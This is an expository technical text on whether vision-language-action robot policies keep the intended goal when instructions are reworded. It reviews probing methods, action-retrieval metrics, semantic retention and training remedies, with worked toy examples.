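A linear probe can miss information that is present. Suppose a feature is positive for stove requests and negative for bowl requests, but the signs swap when the request is a question. Over an even mixture of commands and questions, a linear classifier can't use that feature to tell the two tasks apart. A small neural network could recover the task by combining the feature with a second one that marks questions. It could also memorize more than a linear probe, so comparing its score with the control task is even more important.

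The probe may also be applied at the wrong token positions. GR00T N1.7's language model receives 128 image tokens before the instruction, and each token takes in information only from earlier ones, so the vectors at the image positions can't contain anything about the instruction, however well the model has understood it. The vectors from all positions then pass through a connector, made of four attention blocks that mix information across positions, before reaching the action transformer. After the connector, any position can carry the goal. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* finds that the positions that control the robot's choice of bowl also change across the connector, so a probe at one fixed position could suggest that a goal has appeared or vanished when it has only moved to or from another position.

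Averaging over tokens is also risky. In that study's instructions, one to four tokens name the landmark and 22 belong to other words, the template and separators. An average therefore dilutes the landmark's contribution, and it also varies when the rest of the sentence is reworded. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* shows how harmful averaging can be, though for action tokens rather than instruction tokens. It passes their vectors through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a small number of learned features. π0.5 succeeded in 81% of episodes when the vectors were rebuilt one by one, but in only 3% when they were rebuilt from their average. For SmolVLA the figures were 67.2% and 66.4%, so a pooling method that suits one policy may not suit another. A low probe score from averaged vectors is a reason to try the noun's own tokens or the last token.

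Some low probe scores come from errors in the test set. When a supposed rewording actually asks for a different task, a probe that correctly identifies that task is marked wrong.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A laboratory has ten tasks, each with one canonical sentence and ten rewordings, so 100 rewordings in all. It runs every sentence with the same set of opening images and tests the probe on new images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the last column, each distinct sentence has a random label.

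| Training sentences | Test sentences | Probe | Words only | Probe with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 canonical | 100 rewordings | 71 | 52 | 10 |
| 90 rewordings, nine per task | the other 10, rotating through all 100 | 90 | 74 | 11 |
| 100 rewordings | the same 100, with new images | 99 | 100 | 96 |

The 99% probe score is the least informative in the table. The probe scores only 3 points lower with random labels (its selectivity), and predictions from the words alone are more accurate.

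The 71% is stronger evidence. Suppose the probe is right and the word classifier wrong on 27 rewordings, and the reverse is true on 8. If the two were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur about twice in a thousand tries. The real uncertainty is larger, because the ten rewordings of a task share nouns and so aren't independent tests. Still, the laboratory could reasonably conclude that the vectors identify the task in cases where familiar words don't.

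The rise from 71% to 90% may have come only from the second probe learning from its labels that a range is a stove. The word classifier gained even more from the same extra sentences, 22 points against 19, so the rise doesn't prove that rewording shifts the goal without erasing it. To find out, the laboratory would have to hold out each new noun completely.

None of these figures is specific to failures. Suppose the policy completes the task under 46 of the rewordings and fails under 54, and the first probe is right on 42 of the successes and 29 of the failures. The relevant accuracy is then 29 out of 54, or 54%. In those 29 episodes, the goal was readable at the start but the policy still failed. In the other 25, the encoder may have lost the goal, or the probe may have missed it. Yin and Zhang similarly caution that their averages don't imply that the model understood the request in every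 failed episode.

### Decodable does not mean used

Even a probe that passes every check shows only that information is available. Belinkov (2022) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, that a probe can find a property the network never uses.

Jiang and colleagues tested robot policies with changed-goal instructions, which ask for a different object in the same LIBERO-Object scene. Their probes identified the new target almost perfectly, but π0.5 went for the original object in 86.5% of trials and the requested one in 13.0%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 96.5% and 1.3%.

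Part of the explanation may be that probe accuracy is blind to how prominent the information is. Jiang and colleagues broke the instruction vectors into 12 components and asked how much of each component's variance the target explains beyond what the scene explains:

$$U_{\text{target}}=R^2_{ST}-R^2_S$$

$R^2_{ST}$ is the share of variance that scene and target labels explain together, and $R^2_S$ is the share that the scene alone explains. After fine-tuning, the target's share fell and the scene's rose in all 12 components, at every analysed layer from the second onward. This need not hurt a linear classifier, which can use any direction that separates the targets, even if little of the total variance lies along it.

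*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) points to another way a policy may fail to act on information that a probe can decode. The policy may keep the name "milk" in its vectors but be unable to find the milk in the image, or it may find the milk but not reach for it. A probe for the name can't distinguish these cases.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) took a step from reading towards intervention in *Amnesic Probing*. They fit a linear probe, remove from the vectors the directions it relies on, and repeat until a new linear probe can no longer find the property. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, the edited vector is

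$$h'=h-QQ^\top h$$

The network then finishes its computation from $h'$. The change in its output, compared with the change from removing the same number of random directions, indicates how much the network relied on the property. In the language model BERT, probe accuracy was a poor guide to that reliance. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* applies the same kind of removal to probes that predict a robot's movements.

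For the stove task, researchers could delete the task directions during a canonical run and see whether the robot still turned the knob. That would test whether the policy needs the information. For a reworded run that already fails, they would instead put the canonical vectors back and see whether the robot recovers.

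## Can the intended goal still be decoded after rewording?

Yin and Zhang tested whether the intended goal can still be decoded from VLA-Adapter, π0.5 and SmolVLA when the LIBERO-Goal instructions are reworded. SmolVLA is about as small as VLA-Adapter, but it combines the instruction with the image before passing anything to its action expert.

As in the previous section, the researchers ran the same 100 opening frames with canonical, reworded and wrong-task instructions. The wrong-task instruction is the canonical instruction for the next task on the list. SmolVLA and π0.5 generate actions from random noise, so the researchers also held the noise constant.

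### Matching reworded actions to canonical ones

For each rewording, Yin and Zhang compare the policy's action chunk $a^p$ with the chunks $a^c_1,\dots,a^c_{10}$ that it produces for the ten canonical instructions on the same frame.

To measure closeness, they flatten each chunk into one long vector, subtract an average action $\mu$ and scale the result to length one:

$$\bar a=\frac{a-\mu}{\lVert a-\mu\rVert},\qquad D(a,b)=\lVert\bar a-\bar b\rVert$$

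They estimate $\mu$ from canonical data covering all four LIBERO groups. Subtracting it prevents what all the movements have in common from making every pair of chunks look similar. Both vectors have length one, so $D^2=2-2\cos(\bar a,\bar b)$, which depends on the direction of the two chunks but not their size.

Retrieval@1 is the share of cases in which the nearest canonical chunk belongs to the intended task $y_n$:

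$$\text{Retrieval@1}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\min_{j}D(a^p_n,a^c_{n,j})=y_n\Big]$$

Random guessing would score 0.1. The table also gives success rates from full episodes with the same ten rewordings.

| Policy | Retrieval@1 | Success, canonical | Success, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 0.675 | 94% | 56% |
| SmolVLA | 0.516 | 92% | 7% |
| π0.5 | 0.941 | 96% | 90% |

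All three scores are far above chance, so rewording clearly doesn't remove all information about the task. There are apparently 1,000 cases (100 frames, each with the same ten rewordings), but the scores are less precise than that number suggests because the frames all show nearly the same scene and the rewordings repeat. Even if each rewording counts as a single trial, random guessing would get five or more of the ten right only about once in 600 tries.

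Chance is easy to beat, though, because most of the rewordings keep the original nouns, as in "place the bottle of wine atop the cabinet". A simple rule that picks the canonical sentence with the most word overlap gets nine of the ten right. Overlap here is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two sentences, ignoring possessive endings and the words "the", "of", "and" and "to". The rule fails only on "set the bowl down onto the stovetop", which overlaps equally with "put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate".

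By that standard, only π0.5 does well. VLA-Adapter's opening action is closest to the wrong task in about a third of cases, and SmolVLA's in about half, even though both are nearly always closest to the right task when the wording is familiar. The ten sentences also hardly test new nouns, which did the most harm in LIBERO-Para, so a high score here wouldn't show that a policy can handle an instruction like "turn on the range".

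A policy could also score about 0.7 if its opening movements reflected only which object to approach. Three of the ten tasks start with picking up the bowl and two with picking up the wine bottle. If the opening movements were the same within each of those groups, the nearest chunk would be equally likely to come from any task in that group. The policy would then average one correct answer on the three bowl tasks, one on the two bottle tasks and five on the other five, or seven out of ten. VLA-Adapter's 0.675 is close to that. π0.5's 0.941 is too high for this explanation, so its opening movements must already differ according to where the object is going.

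Some of the mismatches for VLA-Adapter and SmolVLA may therefore be harmless at first. If "lay the bowl down onto the plate" produces an action closest to the one for "put the bowl on the stove", the robot may still be reaching correctly for the bowl. Opening frames can't show whether it will then take the bowl to the plate.

### From actions back to the encoder

Yin and Zhang conclude that the models "successfully retain the correct task identity internally". But the scores above come from the actions predicted at the end of the network, not from the encoder's vectors.

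Part of the inference is valid. The frame is the same for all ten canonical sentences, so only the text can make an action match the intended task more often than chance. In these policies the text reaches the actions through the language model, so the language model must have passed on some information about the task. Actions are in this respect a stricter test than a probe, because the information must also get through the action head.

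A mismatch could come from either the encoder or the action head, so VLA-Adapter's 0.675 doesn't mean its encoder lost the goal in the other third of cases.

Yin and Zhang applied the same calculation to the networks' internal vectors, subtracting each layer's own average. In VLA-Adapter, they recorded the task vectors from the language model and several states in each of the 24 blocks of its action policy. In SmolVLA and π0.5, they recorded the keys and values that attention computes from the instruction tokens, along with the states that lead to the actions. They plotted Retrieval@1 from the language encoder, through the mixing with the image, to the action stages and the final output.

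They present these results as curves without quoting scores for individual layers. They conclude that features from reworded instructions still "predominantly align with their canonical counterparts". This supports a claim about the average rewording, but it doesn't show how often the encoder keeps the goal or which episodes fail. The curves also don't support a ranking of the three encoders, because the same horizontal position stands for different kinds of layer in different models.

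Yin and Zhang also looked for a single kind of breakpoint that would hold across architectures, and set three conditions for it in advance. The gap between rewordings and wrong-task instructions, which they call semantic retention, had to shrink by at least 0.10. Patching in canonical vectors had to remove at least half of the action difference, and patching in another task's vectors had to push the action towards that task. No model met all three conditions. VLA-Adapter's last block appears to meet both patching conditions, so by elimination its drop in retention presumably wasn't clear enough. That would fit a goal that reaches the last block in a form the block handles badly.

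### Do the matches come from the failures?

When the action head causes a rewording failure, the goal should still be decodable even though the episode fails. The averages above mix successes with failures, but they still bound how often this combination occurs. The calculation below assumes that the match rate across all frames also applies to the starting frames of the episodes.

VLA-Adapter fails in 44% of reworded episodes, and its actions match the intended task 67.5% of the time. If every successful episode had a matching action, successes would account for 56 of those 67.5 percentage points. The remaining 11.5 points would mean that about a quarter of the failures also had matching actions. At the other extreme, every failure could have a matching action.

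| Policy | Failures under rewording | Share of failures with a matching opening action |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 44% | between 26% and 100% |
| SmolVLA | 93% | between 48% and 55% |
| π0.5 | 10% | between 41% and 100% |

SmolVLA gives the tightest range because it almost never succeeds. In roughly half of its failures, the first action is closer to the right task than to any of the other nine. That evidently isn't enough for success, since the action can still be far from correct.

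Yin and Zhang base most of their diagnosis on VLA-Adapter. Its opening actions are consistent with the intended goal surviving in anywhere from a quarter to all of its failures, a range too wide to be much help. Reporting Retrieval@1 separately for successful and failed episodes would narrow the range, especially if it were measured on the vectors that enter the action policy.

### When the instruction names a different object

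Jiang and colleagues studied instructions with changed goals, not rewordings. When they changed the object in a LIBERO-Object instruction, such as from "ketchup" to "milk", probes recovered the new object almost perfectly from π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, but the robots mostly went for the old one.

The same happened with two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future video as well as actions. Across the four policies, the robot headed for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. In six scenes on a real robot, π0.5 headed for the original object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

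This doesn't mean that the policies ignore language. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the object names with random nouns such as "lion", and replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence such as "Please inspect the rusty umbrella carefully". The table gives the percentage of LIBERO-Object trials in which the robot completed the original task.

| Policy | Original instruction | Random nouns | Another object on the table named | Random sentence |
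|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 96.6% | 69.5% | 64.9% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% | 94.4% | 90.9% | 52.8% |
| FastWAM | 100.0% | 92.6% | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6% | 83.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% |

For GR00T N1.7 and LingBot-VA, replacing the instruction with a random sentence roughly halves success, whereas naming a different object lowers it much less. The familiar frame, "pick up the … and place it in the basket", seems to matter more than the noun inside it. Perhaps the frame triggers the usual behaviour and the scene then determines which object the robot picks up. The noun has more influence in π0.5. Naming another object on the table lowers success on the original task by almost 29 points, but the robot completes the new task in only 11.5% of trials.

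In LIBERO-Goal's single shared scene, the wording matters more. With a random sentence, π0.5 completes the original task 11.7% of the time and GR00T N1.7 4.0%. With random nouns, π0.5 still completes it 81.5% of the time, but every instruction keeps enough of its wording to identify the task, so this result doesn't show that π0.5 ignores language. The list of words to replace omits "stove" and "wine", so "turn on the stove" is unchanged, and "open the middle lion of the lamp" can only mean the middle drawer. A probe could identify the task from the same leftover words.

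### Where the new target loses its influence

If the name of the new object is in the network, it may fade before it reaches the action expert, or it may get there and have too little effect. Jiang and colleagues looked for an effect on the actions with what they call an action lens. They took the vectors of the action tokens after each layer and applied the policy's own output step to them, as if the network stopped there. They then compared the resulting action estimate with the one for the original instruction:

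$$D_q=\frac{1}{HC}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big(\hat A_{q,h,c}-\hat A_{\text{orig},h,c}\big)^2$$

Here $q$ is the altered instruction, $H$ is the number of steps in the chunk and $C=7$ is the number of action values per step. The camera images, robot state and starting noise were the same for every instruction.

Random sentences generally changed the estimates most, followed by the name of another object on the table, then the name of an object that wasn't there. So the new target reaches the action computation in some form. But $D_q$ measures only how far an action moved, not whether it moved towards the milk. The evidence is also limited, since it comes from one successful episode per policy.

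Next, they estimated how much the action expert draws on the instruction. For each action token $i$, they added up the vectors that attention brings in from input token $j$ across all layers and heads. With $e_{ij}$ as that sum, the share of token $j$ is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{\lVert e_{ij}\rVert}{\sum_{j'}\lVert e_{ij'}\rVert}$$

On LIBERO, instruction tokens account for 25.6% to 27.9% of the total in π0.5 and 18.5% to 23.4% in GR00T N1.7. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction contributes weakly.

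Their own results give reason to doubt that these shares measure how much the instruction controls the policy. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the instruction's share in π0.5 is only about 1.7%. Yet replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowers success there from 72.8% to 48.9%, a relative loss of about a third, similar to that on LIBERO-Object, so a small share can evidently have a large effect. Attention may also have already copied information about the instruction into other tokens, and this method would credit that information to those tokens.

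In one example from π0.5, Jiang and colleagues changed the target in the instruction from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce and followed the attention from the words naming the target to the image. The attention stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then grasped. That would explain how a probe can find "BBQ sauce" in the instruction vectors while the robot reaches for something else. But this is one example, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that the attention caused the mistake.

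The scene may begin to outweigh the target in the instruction vectors during fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues plotted the instruction vectors of π0.5 with UMAP, which flattens high-dimensional vectors into a map and tries to keep neighbours together. Before fine-tuning, the vectors clustered by target in all the layers they inspected. Afterwards, the vectors still clustered by target in the first layer, but they clustered by scene in the middle layers and were scattered in the last layer, with some clustering by target. This agrees with the variance measurements in the previous section.

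None of this applies directly to rewordings. In LIBERO-Object, a policy that follows the scene will still succeed when the instruction is reworded. But when "switch the stove on" fails in LIBERO-Goal, the policy couldn't have inferred the task from the image alone.

### What the near-perfect scores are worth

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* also reports that probes identified the task from OpenVLA-OFT's vectors with 97.7% to 100% accuracy by layer 8 of 32, and from GR00T N1.5's vectors with 100% accuracy. These probes were tested on the benchmark's ordinary tasks, not on reworded instructions or changed goals. Where tasks have different scenes, a probe could get a perfect score using only information from the image.

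For π0.5, a probe in the same study classified the type of prompt with 99.3% accuracy. The prompts included empty ones and ones with "do not" in front of the task, which are easy to tell apart by their words. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. Any information about "not" in the vectors had no visible effect on the robot.

Other decoding accuracies for π0.5 are much lower. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate known groups, told four LIBERO-Goal tasks apart from the vectors of the action expert's last layer with 71.9% accuracy on 114 samples. Guessing would get about 25%. In the vision-language model, goal classification accuracy rose from 56.4% at the first layer to 76.4% at layer 13, then fell to 68.9% at the last.

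The 72% is probably lower than Jiang and colleagues' near-perfect scores partly because the vectors come from different tokens. Theirs came from the instruction tokens, which include the target's name. The expert's vectors come from action tokens, which contain no words, so task information decoded there has passed further through the model. But the robot also moves differently in different tasks, so the classifier could be detecting the movement rather than the task itself.

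A probe can pass one check and fail another. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found this when they probed a fine-tuned π0.5 for progress, the fraction of the task still to go. Their probe on the first layer explained 95% of the variance ($R^2=0.95$). Probes trained on shuffled labels did far worse, even with much more capacity, so memorization didn't explain the result.

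Bhardwaj and colleagues then swapped the noun in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "apple", and left the images unchanged. The robot in the recording was now making no progress on the stated task, but the probe's output hardly changed. The probe had apparently been estimating progress from the images alone. They retrained it at layer 10 with swapped instructions labelled as no progress, and its output then changed when the noun was swapped, though $R^2$ fell to 0.33. Part of this sensitivity may simply come from training on the new labels.

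The table sets out what each study checked.

| Study | Instructions | What the researchers read out | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Zhang | Rewordings | Task with the nearest canonical action | Same frames for every task; wrong-task instructions; no trained probe that could memorize |
| Jiang and colleagues | Changed goals | Named object, from averaged instruction tokens | Held-out samples; a second probe for the scene |
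| *Not All Features Are Created Equal* | Ordinary tasks and altered prompts | Task or type of prompt | Cross-validation for the four-task test |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Changed goals | Progress | Held-out episodes; shuffled labels; swapped nouns |

Jiang and colleagues report neither a random-label control nor a words-only comparison for their probes, and *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports neither for its task-identification scores. The words-only comparison matters more here, because even with a random-label control, the probe might only be recognizing a familiar noun.

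The swap test of Bhardwaj and colleagues needs a counterpart for rewordings. A probe for the goal should predict the same goal for "turn on the stove" and "turn on the range", and a different one for "put the bowl on the stove". It would be good evidence that the encoder had kept the goal if a probe trained on only the ten canonical sentences still predicted the stove task for "turn on the range" in episodes where the robot then failed. This result would not show how far the vectors had moved from those for the canonical sentence.

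## Do different wordings reach the same point in the goal embedding?

A probe can identify the right task while the robot does the wrong one, because the probe and the action head may use the same vector differently. For example, in a goal embedding with two coordinates, the canonical instruction "turn on the stove" might be at (2, 0), another task, "put the bowl on the plate", at (−2, 0), and the rewording "switch the stove on" at (1.8, 3). If the probe uses the first coordinate and the action head uses the first minus the second, the rewording gives the probe 1.8, close to the stove instruction's 2, but gives the action head −1.2, closer to the bowl task's −2.

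| Instruction | Embedding | Probe | Action head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the stove (canonical) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Put the bowl on the plate | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| Switch the stove on | (1.8, 3) | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| Switch the stove on, second coordinate deleted | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Another rewording of the stove task | (5, 3) | 5 | 2 |

For "switch the stove on", the probe gets 1.8, close to the canonical 2, and correctly identifies the target as the stove. The action head gets −1.2, which is much closer to −2 than to 2, so the robot goes for the bowl. Deleting the second coordinate brings the head back to 1.8, so the rewording's vector already contained the information the robot needed.

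As in the toy model from the first section, the second coordinate is zero for both canonical sentences, so training did not push the head to ignore it.

In the last row, by contrast, the rewording lies farther from the canonical sentence than the bowl task does (4.24 against 4), yet the action head's output is exactly the same as for the canonical sentence. Different wordings therefore need to agree only along the directions that affect the head's output, even if they reach different points. If the head multiplies the embedding by a matrix $W$, a rewording changes its output by $W(h_{\text{para}}-h_{\text{canon}})$, so any part of the shift that $W$ maps to zero has no effect. Real action heads are nonlinear, but for small shifts the matrix of derivatives at the canonical point can be used as $W$.

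### Measuring closeness

Researchers rarely know which directions an action head uses, so they usually start with general measures. Euclidean distance, $\lVert a-b\rVert$, is the length of the straight line between two points. Cosine similarity, $a\cdot b/(\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert)$, depends only on the angle between two vectors and ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction).

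In the goal embedding, "Switch the stove on" is at a distance of 3.01 from the canonical stove sentence and 4.84 from the bowl task, with cosines of 0.51 and −0.51 respectively. It is closer to the stove task by both measures, which agrees with the probe but not with the action head.

Cosine ignores length, so it treats (0.2, 0) and (2, 0) as identical even though the head would read 0.2 from the first and 2 from the second. Euclidean distance depends on length, which makes it hard to compare across layers or models whose vectors differ in size.

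Cosine also misleads when all the vectors share a large common part, as a network's internal vectors often do. Suppose every embedding in the example had a third coordinate of 10. The cosine between the two canonical tasks would rise from −1 to 0.92, and the cosine between the stove sentence and its rewording from 0.51 to 0.96, so both pairs would look similar. Subtracting the average vector first, which is called centring, removes the common part and restores the original values. Yin and Zhang's distance, given in the previous section, centres the vectors and then scales each one to length one.

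An easier approach is to compare the sentences in an off-the-shelf sentence-embedding model, without examining the policy's internals. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* did this for 210 rewordings. For base OpenVLA, rewordings closer to the training sentence tended to reduce success less (rank correlation 0.47). The relation was weak for OpenVLA-OFT and absent for π0.5. An outside encoder can therefore give some indication of which sentences a fragile policy will fail on, but it's a poor substitute for measuring the policy's own vectors.

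### Semantic retention

On centred vectors of length one, "switch the stove on" is at a distance of 0.99 from the canonical sentence. This distance is hard to interpret by itself. Almost any change to the text moves the vectors a little, so zero isn't a useful standard. A distance near zero isn't necessarily a good sign either, because a policy that ignores language would produce near-zero distances for every instruction.

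A wrong-task instruction in the same scene supplies the missing scale. If the rewording moves the vectors much less than a change of task does, the policy is treating the two sentences as similar requests. Yin and Zhang express this as semantic retention:

$$R=\frac{D_{\text{wrong}}-D_{\text{para}}}{D_{\text{wrong}}+D_{\text{para}}}$$

$D_{\text{para}}$ is the average distance from the canonical result to the reworded one, and $D_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average distance from the canonical result to the wrong-task one. $R$ is 1 if rewording changes nothing, 0 if it changes as much as switching tasks does, and negative if it changes more. In the example, the two tasks point in opposite directions, so $D_{\text{wrong}}=2$ and

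$$R=\frac{2-0.985}{2+0.985}\approx 0.34$$

For a policy that ignores language, both distances are tiny and $R$ is mostly noise, so $D_{\text{wrong}}$ needs checking too.

Yin and Zhang report these values for the actions that each policy predicts:

| Policy | $D_{\text{wrong}}/D_{\text{para}}$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 1.872 | 0.303 |
| VLA-Adapter | 2.752 | 0.467 |
| π0.5 | 4.051 | 0.604 |

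The ranking matches the policies' success on the same rewordings (7%, 56% and 90%), though three policies are too few to establish a relation. SmolVLA nearly always fails even though changing the task moves its actions almost twice as far as rewording does, so a positive value doesn't guarantee success. As with Retrieval@1, Yin and Zhang give no numbers for the internal layers, so these values don't measure how close the goal embeddings are.

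A positive $R$ doesn't imply that the response to a rewording stays closer to the intended task than to a different one, although Yin and Zhang interpret it that way. Both distances are measured from the canonical result. In the example, the action head's outputs are 2 for the canonical sentence, −1.2 for the rewording and −2 for the bowl task. The plain distances between these outputs give a $D_{\text{para}}$ of 3.2 and a $D_{\text{wrong}}$ of 4, so $R$ is 0.11. But the output for the rewording is only 0.8 from the output for the bowl task. Retrieval@1 would detect this error because it uses the distance from the rewording to each candidate.

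The choice of wrong task inflates $R$ further. Yin and Zhang always use the next task on the list, and in all ten pairs the two tasks begin with different objects. For example, they compare "put the bowl on the stove" with a task about the wine bottle rather than with "put the bowl on the plate", which starts with the same grasp. Wrong tasks that start with the same movement would give a smaller $D_{\text{wrong}}$ and a lower $R$.

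### Removing the wording directions

In the two-dimensional example, the second coordinate is a wording direction: reworded instructions differ systematically from canonical ones along it, whatever the task. Yin and Zhang looked for such directions in VLA-Adapter. They already knew that the vectors for the two wordings differed, and wanted to know whether the difference followed a pattern that the action policy was mishandling.

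They again held out two tasks at a time and used the other eight to find 32 directions that consistently separated the language model's outputs for canonical sentences from its outputs for rewordings. They then removed the components along those directions from the outputs for the held-out tasks and ran the action policy on what remained.

The action gap is the root-mean-square difference between the canonical and reworded action chunks, relative to the size of the actions. Removing the wording directions cut the gap from 0.4361 to 0.2282. Removing 32 random directions, which changed the vectors by the same amount, left it at 0.4386, so a change of that size doesn't help by itself. In 20 full episodes, removing the wording directions raised success from 55% to 90%.

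This is strong evidence that the rewording's own vectors still held the goal, because the edit only removes directions from them. Those directions came from eight other tasks, so they couldn't indicate which of the two remaining tasks the user wanted. The scene couldn't either, because all ten tasks share it. When the robot did the correct task, the information must have come from the reworded sentence. Copying in vectors from a canonical run gives weaker evidence, because those vectors would contain the goal even if the rewording had lost it.

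The success figures come from only 20 episodes per condition, with 11 successes before and 18 after. If both conditions used the same starting states, at most two episodes got worse and seven to nine improved. A change that lopsided would occur by chance about 2% to 7% of the time, depending on the exact split. Yin and Zhang report the random-direction comparison only for the action gap, not for success. Their protocol also includes deleting task directions, which should damage the action, but they give no result for it.

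About half of the action gap remained after the removal, though the robot evidently didn't need it to close completely. Some of the remaining gap may come from shifts specific to one sentence, which wouldn't show up consistently across eight tasks, and some may come from a loss of information about the task.

The method also needs pairs of canonical and reworded sentences to estimate the directions, which is why Yin and Zhang use it to diagnose failures and not to repair them. A new task wouldn't need its own pair, since the directions carried over to unseen tasks, but a new kind of rewording might. The 55% starting point suggests that the 20 episodes used Yin and Zhang's ten handwritten rewordings, most of which keep the original nouns. The shift caused by saying "range" for "stove" would recur only in tasks that mention the stove, so directions that hold across tasks might miss it.

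### Do rewordings share the same error?

If many rewordings shift the embedding in the same way, combining them shouldn't help much. For example, the average of (1.8, 3) and (2.2, 3) is (2, 3), for which the action head outputs −1, which is still wrong. If the shifts pointed in unrelated directions, they could cancel. The average of (1.8, 3) and (1.8, −3) is (1.8, 0), for which the head outputs 1.8.

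*Paraphrase Consensus* tested a related idea on base OpenVLA in LIBERO-Spatial. At every step, the policy predicted an action for each of three rewordings, and the robot carried out the medoid, the action closest to the others.

| What the robot carried out | Success |
|---|---|
| Action for the canonical instruction | 85.6% |
| Action for one rewording, kept for the whole episode | 47.6% |
| Medoid of the actions for three rewordings | 53.2% |
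| Action for whichever of three rewordings the policy was most confident in | 57.6% |
| Medoid of four random samples for one rewording | 58.0% |

Taking several samples for one rewording helps somewhat, so random variation in the actions accounts for part of the loss. But none of these methods comes within 27 points of the result with the canonical instruction, and *Paraphrase Consensus* attributes the rest of the loss to a bias that the rewordings share.

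That is consistent with common wording directions but doesn't show that they exist. The medoid is one of the three actions, not their average, so if all three are badly wrong in unrelated ways, the robot still carries out a wrong action. The measurements also cover actions rather than embeddings, and the action head could produce similar errors from quite different embeddings.

### Training wordings to agree

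The obvious remedy is to vary the wording during training, so that the action head is exposed to the second coordinate and learns to ignore it. *Paraphrase Consensus* fine-tuned base OpenVLA on its original LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations but replaced the instructions with 210 rewordings. Before this training, rewording lowered success by 38.0 points. Afterwards, success was 2.0 points higher with reworded instructions than with canonical ones, a difference within the noise. In a control model given the same amount of extra training on canonical instructions, rewording still lowered success by 32.0 points. The improvement carried over to rewordings withheld from training. Success under wrong-task instructions stayed below 3%, so the policy was still using the language.

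The wordings still didn't produce the same actions. The average distance between the actions for four wordings of a task fell by only about a quarter, from 0.281 to 0.204, while the loss of success disappeared. The two figures come from different episodes, so the comparison is rough. A policy can succeed despite some difference in its actions, and therefore in its embeddings.

Training on varied wording doesn't always work this well. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA on 27,222 rewordings and tested it on 200 LIBERO-Para episodes, where many sentences also replace the noun. Success rose from 8% to 36.5%, but success on canonical instructions fell from 83% to 67%.

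Other methods add a term to the training loss that rewards agreement directly. An alignment loss pulls internal vectors together. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (2023) is an early example from robotics that aligns an instruction with a pair of images, one of the starting scene and one of the goal. It uses a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. With $z_i$ as the embedding of instruction $i$, $v_j$ as the embedding of image pair $j$ and $\tau$ as a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between candidates, the usual form in one direction is

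$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\cos(z_i,v_j)/\tau)}$$

The numerator pulls an instruction towards the images for its own task, and the denominator pushes it away from the images for other tasks. Without that push, a network could reach a low loss by sending every instruction to the same point, so all wordings would match but the embedding would no longer distinguish tasks. Two wordings of one task should end up near each other because both move towards similar images.

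But a contrastive loss may not bring the wordings close enough together. Suppose the two canonical points in the example are the targets and $\tau$ is 0.1. The InfoNCE loss for "switch the stove on" is then about 0.00003, because the right task is clearly the nearest. A contrastive loss rewards much the same thing that a probe measures, so training on it here would do almost nothing to remove the shift that sends the robot to the bowl.

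*Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) presents a later method of this kind, which aligns a policy's action features with the instruction's embedding in a separate, frozen vision-language model. It reports that on LIBERO, the cosine similarity between the two reflects whether an episode succeeds. It is unclear which causes which, since a robot that has already gone wrong sees unusual images, and these could change its action features. The similarity also compares action features with an instruction, not two wordings of the same request.

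A consistency loss can instead act on the policy's output, which targets the disagreement that affects the robot's behavior. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to give the same actions when its input changes but the task doesn't. Its 17 test disturbances include reworded instructions, camera noise, lighting changes and errors in the robot's movements. Across these disturbances, the average success rate with π0, the predecessor of π0.5, rose by 12.6 points. This average is weak evidence about rewording because it combines so many kinds of disturbance, and part of the gain comes from a separate loss for action noise.

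Work on camera position shows how this kind of loss can fail. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trains a flow-matching policy to predict the same movement from two views of the same moment. Success with displaced cameras rose from 79.8% to 87.2%, but fell to 25.8% when the training pairs combined views of different moments. In an earlier version of the setup, making the consistency term five times as strong lowered success from 80.9% to 68.1%.

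Rewordings carry the same danger. If a consistency loss treats an ambiguous sentence such as "put the dish on the stove" as a rewording of the bowl task, it may pull the embeddings of two tasks together. Human checks of training pairs are therefore at least as important as checks of test sentences.

### When wordings do reach the same point

Arora and colleagues go further and map many wordings to exactly the same point. Their policy, CoBoVLA, describes each step of a task with six codes, each from a list of 32. They train the list on pairs of rewordings, so that the codes for one sentence must predict the codes for the other. An encoder then assigns each new sentence to the nearest codes. In the two-dimensional example, if the only available codes were (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the encoder would assign "switch the stove on" to (2, 0), removing the shift.

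Discrete codes make it easy to report agreement alongside success. The encoder gave 84.5% of the 4,092 LIBERO-Para sentences the same codes as their canonical instructions. The robot succeeded in 91.0% of episodes when the codes matched and 27.2% when they differed, compared with 91.4% for the canonical instructions themselves.

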